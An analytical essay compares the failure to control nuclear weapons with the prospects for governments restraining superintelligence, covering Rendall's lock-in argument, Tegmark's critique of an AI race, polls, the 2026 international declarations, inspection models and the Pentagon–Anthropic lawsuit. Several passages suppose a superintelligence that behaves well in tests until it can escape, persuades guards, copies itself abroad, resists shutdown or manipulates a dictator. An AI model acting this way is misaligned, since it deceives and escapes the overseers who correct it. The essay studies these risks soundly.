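Matthew Rendall's article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) tries to explain why governments did not act together to eliminate nuclear weapons, as might be expected if the weapons threatened everyone. In international relations, securitisation means treating something as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritisation means doing this on behalf of a larger group, such as all humanity. Rendall builds on work by the late Nathan Sears.

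Part of his explanation is that people disagreed about the threat when acting would have been easiest. As he writes in a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and industries had grown up around the bomb, which made it hard to remove. This pattern is called the Collingridge dilemma. When asked in 1965 about talks with Moscow to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, Oppenheimer replied that they were twenty years too late and should have begun the day after Trinity.

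Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, while making the worst war far more destructive. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to the next. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century is about 63%. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as distant and beyond their control.

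Britain's decision to build the bomb suggests that disagreement about the danger was not always the main obstacle to avoiding it. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, saw the danger clearly. In a secret memorandum of 28 August 1945, reproduced in *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, he urged a bold approach to Truman and Stalin to save civilisation. In January 1947, with no agreement to remove the danger, he and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. They doubted that the United States would always protect Britain, and the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, did not want his successors to face American officials without a bomb.

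In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical plans for international control can win broad support, although some of that support may be shallow or cynical.

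Unlike Rendall, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that nuclear states cling to the routines of deterrence, despite the danger, because those routines give them a stable sense of identity. This explanation fits Bevin's concern for status, but it fits Truman's hydrogen bomb decision less well, since fear of a Soviet bomb is enough to explain that decision.

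Rendall thinks AI could become locked in the same way. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do, and he argues that the danger from superintelligence may also persist, because alignment may be a long and messy process and a system aligned today might not stay aligned. Many people instead expect the danger to end once researchers have solved alignment. Rendall borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. They earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung it is. A government that looked only one rung ahead might always allow another step.

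### What carries over to superintelligence

Fear of a rival drove most of these decisions to go ahead, and it was often mistaken. Germany had no serious bomb programme after 1942, and American intelligence had good evidence of this by late 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. Moscow was wrong about American germ weapons. The hydrogen bomb is the only case in which the rival was clearly doing what its opponents feared. If American officials are wrong about a Chinese race to superintelligence, the record suggests that they could stay wrong for years, and that a project begun for this reason could continue after the reason had gone.

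Small groups also decided in secret, advised largely by people with a stake in the decision, and the same would probably be true of superintelligence. The Sverdlovsk leak did not stop the Soviet programme, so a limited AI accident might change little either. However, a leak in a closed Soviet city was easier to hide than an AI breaking into computers abroad would be.

The Trinity calculation would be much harder to repeat for superintelligence. The physicists knew what air is made of and how quickly it radiates heat, so they could compare an extreme assumption about fusion with a known loss of energy. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a superintelligence would behave. A government could adopt Compton's limit of three in a million, but it couldn't reliably tell whether a project met it.

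These weapons also had no aims of their own. Unlike nitrogen or anthrax spores, a superintelligence might behave harmlessly in a test and cause harm later, or persuade a guard to open a door. A hydrogen bomb is dangerous mainly because people may use it, and its owner can decide not to. A superintelligence that had escaped control might cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to use it.

The best evidence that a leader would accept a double-digit risk of disaster comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade even though, as he later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen, he thought the chance of war was between one in three and even. But he could adjust the risk as the crisis developed, and he ended it partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. The builders of a superintelligence might not be able to back out. Historians can also study only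 the gambles that humanity survived, so its survival is weak evidence that leaders judged the odds well.

The governments that showed restraint could do so because they had other means of defense or faced less danger. Nixon had nuclear weapons, Sweden had its air force and probable American help, and South Africa's enemies had become less threatening. A government that believed superintelligence would overcome every other weapon would see no substitute for it. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, the nuclear powers could turn down superintelligence because its effects might be uncontrollable and they could defend themselves without it. Nixon gave up biological weapons for much the same reasons.

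They would be giving up more than Nixon did, however, because renouncing germ weapons cost the American economy almost nothing, while superintelligence might bring cures and enormous growth. It would also be harder to confirm that a rival had stopped. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical. In this respect superintelligence resembles the Soviet germ programme, which Biopreparat hid for years behind vaccine production.

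## What could make governments hold back?

The governments that gave up nuclear or biological weapons mostly felt safe enough without them. Rulers might turn down superintelligence for a more selfish reason, because it could take away their own power. Voters and foreign governments might also press them to hold back, though neither has yet stopped the United States or China from letting companies keep working towards it.

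### Why rulers might be afraid

People who doubt that governments would race to superintelligence point out that an AI nobody can command is useless to a ruler. It might also threaten rulers before it threatened most other people, because a system that resisted interference would first have to deal with whoever had the authority to shut it down. China's army answers to the Communist Party rather than the state, on a principle Mao laid down in 1938. Leaders this careful about who controls the army have little reason to build something more powerful that they might not be able to control.

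Elon Musk says he has warned Chinese leaders that a superintelligence could supplant the Communist Party. In July 2023 he told two members of Congress, in an online discussion, that he had spent much of a recent trip to China talking to senior officials about AI safety. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he thought they had taken the warning seriously. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said. Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* that Musk came away believing that Beijing would help to build an international framework for AI.

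This is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, because the account is Musk's own and officials had reason to agree politely with a man who had built a huge car factory in Shanghai. Musk acknowledged "some vested interest in China". Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, replied that even if Chinese officials had taken the warning seriously, it would not slow China's AI work enough. He expected Xi Jinping to use AI to cement "totalitarian control". Musk's own fears did not stop him from pursuing AI either. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but he thought a pause was unrealistic, and he launched his AI company, xAI, the same day.

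The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable to capture by AI. In the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he points out that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them had to fear their own subordinates. Harari says an AI in a dictatorship would have to "manipulate just a single paranoid individual", whereas one that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

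After the Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what he heard and used that control to ruin rivals. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31, reportedly after a relative got a warning letter through. A ruler whose AI handled all his correspondence might never receive such a warning.

Harari's argument gives dictators a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that they will be, and he seems to doubt it himself. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a guide to his 2024 book, quotes his view that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". Harari has also said that the only thing missing for an AI takeover of an authoritarian regime is enough trust in the algorithm among its leaders. A ruler might come to trust an AI gradually, after years of good advice, and by then would no longer be looking for signs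 of a coup.

### The "entente delusion"

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Under his plan, the coalition would gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

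Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, criticised this strategy, known as the entente, in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Both would lose, he argues, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West raced, China would almost certainly race too, and both sides would neglect safety. He expects this to end in the overthrow of the US government and every other human centre of power.

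Tegmark also thinks that governments could have most of what they want without taking this risk. He proposes that they develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Such tools can already predict the shapes of proteins, and they could make driving safer and factories more productive. He observes that today's military AI is also tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. He thinks AGI would add so little value for now that delaying it by a couple of decades would be worthwhile.

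This makes the sceptics' case much stronger. A ruler choosing between superintelligence and no AI at all might well take the risk, but one who can have excellent AI tools has less to gain from superintelligence and just as much to lose. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, the gain is smaller still.

Rulers also have reason to be disappointed with AI as a tool of control. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that an autocrat using any system to predict dissent must choose between flagging more innocent people and missing more dissidents. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are plotting against the government. A sensitive system might catch 900 of them but also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people, and police questioning would turn some of them against the regime. A less sensitive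 system might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 600 plotters. According to the article, China has swung between tighter and looser settings. A ruler could conclude that AI is overrated, or that he needs a more accurate system.

### Why fear may not be enough

Rulers can fear uncontrollable AI and still believe that their own AI will obey them. According to the headline of a September 2026 *New York Times* report cited by Rendall and colleagues, Trump said that reining in AI takes only a smart president. Tegmark describes similar confidence outside politics. He notes that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and other supporters of the entente agree with him that a smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control of theirs.

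Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees with him to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because if it lost the race it would want the winner to have the plan too. This is persuasive about what a company would want if it lost, but a company that expects to win might keep its methods secret to protect its lead. A ruler who hears of such a plan cannot easily check it.

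Warnings about superintelligence can also make it more attractive. Musk's warning to Chinese officials that it could unseat their government also implied that it could unseat the American one. A leader who believes that the system would be overwhelmingly powerful, but not that it would be hard to control, has a reason to hurry. Sceptics may be less likely to take the risk than people who take the technology seriously, since a government that expects only a better chatbot will not risk much to get one.

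Some people understand the danger of losing control of superintelligence but fear permanent authoritarian rule more. A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay thought the main disagreement was whether loss of control is more likely or worse than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei considers lasting authoritarianism much more likely unless somebody acts to prevent it. A president who shared that view could accept everything Tegmark says about the technical problem and still race to build superintelligence.

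Even a cautious ruler may never face a decision that looks dangerous. Suppose a government upgrades its AI ten times without a serious accident. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is still compatible with a risk of up to 26% per upgrade. Showing that the risk was below three in a million, Compton's limit for the Trinity test, would take about a million safe upgrades. This calculation assumes that every upgrade is equally risky. If the risk grows with capability, ten safe upgrades are even weaker evidence that the eleventh will be safe, though they will probably make the ruler more confident.

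Tool AI has a similar weakness. Tegmark defines a tool partly by whether people can control it, which a ruler and his critics would disagree about. An AI that writes software is a tool when it fixes a bug in a tax office's computers. It is arguably still a tool when it helps to design its own successor, but the successor may not be one. So a government that bought only tools could still end up with superintelligence.

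Tegmark would create a moment of choice by law. Before selling or even developing a potentially uncontrollable system, a company would have to show regulators that the risk was acceptably low. He cites the standards for nuclear reactors, a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year, and for jet engines, a failure rate below 0.0001% an hour. Engineers can support such figures because they understand how these machines fail and, for jet engines, have many millions of hours of airline use to draw on. AI developers have no comparable method, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to refuse every application for now, which is what Tegmark intends, but one under pressure to beat China might accept weaker evidence.

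### What voters want

Public pressure is one reason an elected government might insist on the stricter rule. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

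The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Opinion was similar a year later, when 64% of US adults in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties favoured a slower pace. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

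Opponents of a ban say it would help rival countries. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The polls provide little evidence of how voters would respond to this objection. Someone can want a slower pace and also want the United States to stay ahead, and might answer differently if a question mentioned a Chinese superintelligence. When people vote, they also weigh their concern about AI against prices, healthcare and immigration.

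So far public opinion has affected state law more than federal policy. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress has not passed the bill to ban superintelligence. A president who wants to keep pursuing superintelligence can therefore ignore the polls for now, but that would be harder after an accident, because millions of mildly worried people might start to care a great deal.

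### Is the danger looking worse to governments?

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would bring them closer to the threshold for a moratorium. They first cite a March 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind declared that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity.

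In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks from AI. Britain and the United States founded safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them.

Nearly all of this dates from 2023 and 2024, and several of the governments involved later changed course. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The laboratories did not pause in 2023 either. These statements and new institutions are therefore not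 evidence that concern kept rising after 2024, and a poll taken only once cannot establish whether it was rising at all.

The paper is also not neutral, since two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement and paid for some of the polling. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the letter, the statement and the paper's reading of them are not three independent signs of alarm.

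Newer evidence supports the claim more strongly, at least outside Washington. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to a Senate hearing, and within weeks about 20 governments were asking for international controls. Governments' concern seems to have risen in 2023, fallen in 2025 and risen again in 2026, which suggests it depends on recent events and who holds office.

Rising fear would not necessarily make a moratorium more likely, because in the model, leaders' willingness to race depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. Suppose that leaders rate a safe victory at 20 and a catastrophe at −100, making the catastrophe five times as bad as victory is good. A frightening incident then lowers their rating of a catastrophe to −150, but the AI advances behind the incident also convince them that victory is worth 40. The ratio falls from 5 to 3.75, so they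 are more willing to race even though they are more afraid.

### Pressure from other countries

Renewed concern has produced a series of international appeals. On 21 September 2026, leaders including those of Finland, Norway, Canada and Germany issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases of capable AI systems getting round the safeguards in tests. The United States did not join them (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026).

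*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how the group formed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The leaders and their aides saw the United States as reluctant to confront the risks of a technology that was lifting its stock market. Støre summed up Trump's position as caring only about beating China. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls but said the situation now required practical solutions.

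On 9 November French President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists loss of control as a risk and includes a promise of common methods for evaluating the most advanced models. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They also promised to be able to shut down models during training, during internal use and after release. This promise covers only operations they control, so it would not help with a copy that had already escaped.

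Sources differ on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. The signatories set no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

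Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further. He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution.

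These governments have different aims. The Barbados summit's final document urged more investment in AI for poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of chips for them to share. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. A government that hopes to catch up may support human control of the most advanced models but object to a moratorium that would keep today's leaders ahead. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts do want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

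The countries that signed in Paris could not stop superintelligence by themselves, since the leading projects are in the United States and China, but they do have some influence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Japan supplies essential materials. Countries with large markets can also bar AI systems that fail their safety tests. But companies could accept losing some foreign sales if they expected superintelligence to be worth far more, and no government has threatened to use these powers to force a halt.

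Company leaders are also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. This division matters to governments because it weakens the claim that only outsiders want restraint.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

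An agreement that left out either the United States or China would do little to reassure the other. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where American officials complained about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, officials from the two countries were meeting to discuss AI governance, though Brookings said their positions were moving further apart.

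The nuclear agreement was relatively easy because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway, so each could keep the promise without worrying much about whether the other did. A moratorium on superintelligence would be harder, because a state that kept its promise while its rival cheated might lose everything it hoped to protect.

If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and began copying itself onto computers in China, a quick warning would help both governments. But it would also reveal how capable the American system was and how badly its owners had guarded it. Governments could agree in advance on what a warning must contain, so that officials would not have to argue about it during the emergency.

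### Why verification matters

Two governments might both prefer a moratorium and still fail to keep one, because neither knows what the other prefers. Roussel and colleagues treat self-interest as necessary for a moratorium but acknowledge it may not be enough without ways to verify compliance. In their model, a state that considers catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good will hold back only if it is at least about 79% sure that its rival will too.

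Suppose such a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is secretly racing. It sends inspectors who would find a secret project 80% of the time and would wrongly accuse an honest country 5% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises to about 83%, and the state can hold back. If the inspectors would find a secret project only 30% of the time, a clean report raises the chance to just 58%, and the state races. Poor inspections could therefore cause a race that neither side wanted, even if the rival was honest.

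An honest government has a selfish reason to let inspectors in, because its own restraint does not protect it if the other side believes it is cheating. But inspections can also lead to false accusations. With one inspection a year and a 5% chance of a false accusation each time, an honest country has about a 40% chance of being wrongly accused at least once in ten years. A workable agreement would need a way to investigate an accusation before anyone acted on it.

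Arms control offers a partial model. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors could similarly count advanced chips as they leave the few factories able to make them, and look for undeclared large data centres by their electricity consumption.

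Counting chips would not reveal what they were being used for, however. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. To find out what a data centre was training, inspectors might need records of how much computing each training run used and perhaps access to the models themselves, both of which a spy would want. A list of data centres would also identify targets for sabotage.

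Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and even allow countries to make binding commitments. An AI inspector could examine a rival's secret code and report only whether the code broke the rules. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and AGI might arrive only shortly before the superintelligence that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Delay would also make cheating easier to hide. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a project needed 100,000 chips today and the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, it would need only about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors could probably find the larger project from its electricity supply, but the smaller one might fit in an ordinary office building.

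## Who would actually decide?

In the United States, private companies build the leading AI systems and mostly set their own pace. OpenAI, for example, announced its own slowdown in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. A government could therefore end up with a superintelligence on its territory that it never decided to pursue. Treaties and inspections, however, are based on the assumption that governments decide whether anyone builds one.

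### Inheriting a superintelligence

Officials might keep a superintelligence they would never have agreed to build. Suppose they would accept at most a 5% risk of losing control, and they think building and first running such a system carries a 10% risk. They would refuse to build it. But if a company built the system anyway and it behaved well for a month, officials might put the remaining risk at 2% and decide to keep it. This could be a terrible mistake, because a system that planned to escape might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding.

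The company would have taken the first gamble for its own reasons, such as keeping its investors and beating its competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the actual AGI race is mainly between American companies. A company can lose its customers to a competitor within months, so it may be less willing than a government to wait for safety work.

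### Would the government take over?

Some people expect governments to step in well before a company finishes a superintelligence. They argue that states will want to control AGI once they see it as a route to power, as they did with nuclear weapons. Security agencies would probably notice first, because their job is to think about threats and the balance of power. They could start without nationalising anything, by sending two officials to each laboratory to ask to follow its progress. The company would understand that the government might use force or legal powers if it refused.

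The US government already has legal powers to go further. It can restrict exports of technology with military uses and keep some patent applications secret. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. Congress can also pass new laws quickly after a shock. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, it gave a government commission ownership of all the material in the country that could fuel a bomb.

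But Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, and AGI may give no such clear signal before it is finished. Officials may also not believe in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Even officials who believed in it might still be reviewing their policy when an intelligence explosion began.

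Governments have also found software hard to control. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but programmers spread it anyway, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000. A model's weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but training the model takes huge data centres that are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. A government could probably control who builds the first superintelligence more easily than who gets a copy.

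American companies can fight a government takeover in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Companies can also try to elect politicians who would leave them alone. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in August 2025 that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Chinese companies are far less able to protect themselves through courts or elections.

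A government could take over AGI projects without wanting superintelligence. It might only want to keep AGI away from terrorists and rival states, and having fewer projects would reduce the chance of an accident. But officials who took over for safety would then own the most powerful AI in the country, and others in the government would soon want to use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

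A dispute over Anthropic's Claude models is the best test so far of how the US government treats an AI company that refuses its demands. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out cyberattacks. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

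In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that lawmakers had not written the surveillance laws with AI's abilities in mind, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts as undisputed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

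On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

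The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence.

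The formal designation followed on 3 March and relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. Congress passed the older law in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by an "adversary", which the Pentagon had taken in its own instructions to mean foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile groups. The 2018 law also covers security risks in government purchases, and companies challenge its use directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

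The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, one of its senior officials. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, but argued that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

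On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had broken the 2010 law, which does not let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another supplier.

The Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and permitted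 by contract, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic would not need access to a model already in use to do this, because it trains each new model before handing it over.

The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

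### What the government wanted from Anthropic

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute does not prove that the Pentagon was planning either use. Officials may have wanted to keep the option open or objected to a company setting any limits. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto over the department.

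The case for Hegseth's position is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own moral rules to its contracts, commanders might discover during a battle that the rules prohibited what they needed the software to do. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions if officials phoned when the need arose. Anthropic replied that military operations were not its business and that its two restrictions concerned only broad areas of use. A supplier can also normally decide what it will sell, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

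The Pentagon did much more than find another supplier. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in part because he saw conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential just before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth used both threats to try to get AI without a company's conditions attached.

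This is good evidence that the US government wants control over how it uses AI, but not that it wants superintelligence. The two sides were arguing about contract terms for existing models, and neither asked for a more capable one. The administration was willing to lose a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept the two restrictions, so it did not value capability above everything else.

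The administration had sworn never to deal with Anthropic again, but its attitude softened when the company had a more capable model to offer. In April Anthropic briefed officials on the model, Mythos, and then gave government partners access. Within weeks, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

After Anthropic refused, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, which fits the earlier point that a government facing several companies needs only one to agree. A company that alone had superintelligence would be in a much stronger position to refuse, but that would also make officials more likely to force it to cooperate. The courts might be too slow to help. Anthropic sued in March, and it took six months to win its first final ruling.

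### Who benefits from the idea of a race?

Companies can also influence a government by shaping what it fears. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. A companion article by Lu in Transformer describes who made the argument, what they wanted and what they got.

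According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules.

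Defence companies benefited too. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Several of Trump's AI officials also came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, who was responsible for proposing a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence", used to be a managing director at Scale AI.

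Lu contrasts this story with China's actual plans. The final version of the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". But the government has not pooled the country's chips in one project, a step Lu considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI.

This kind of research can show who used the argument and who gained, but not how much difference the argument made. The Pentagon might have asked for the same money if no company had mentioned China. Companies have also cited the threat from China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says China's progress is a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says America will win by selling its technology to the world. Officials could not have given both companies what they wanted, so they must have made some choices of their own.

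Researchers and journalists who study lobbying can have interests too. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has close links with Anthropic and also funded research groups that, in her account, helped shape President Biden's chip restrictions. Lu accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it.

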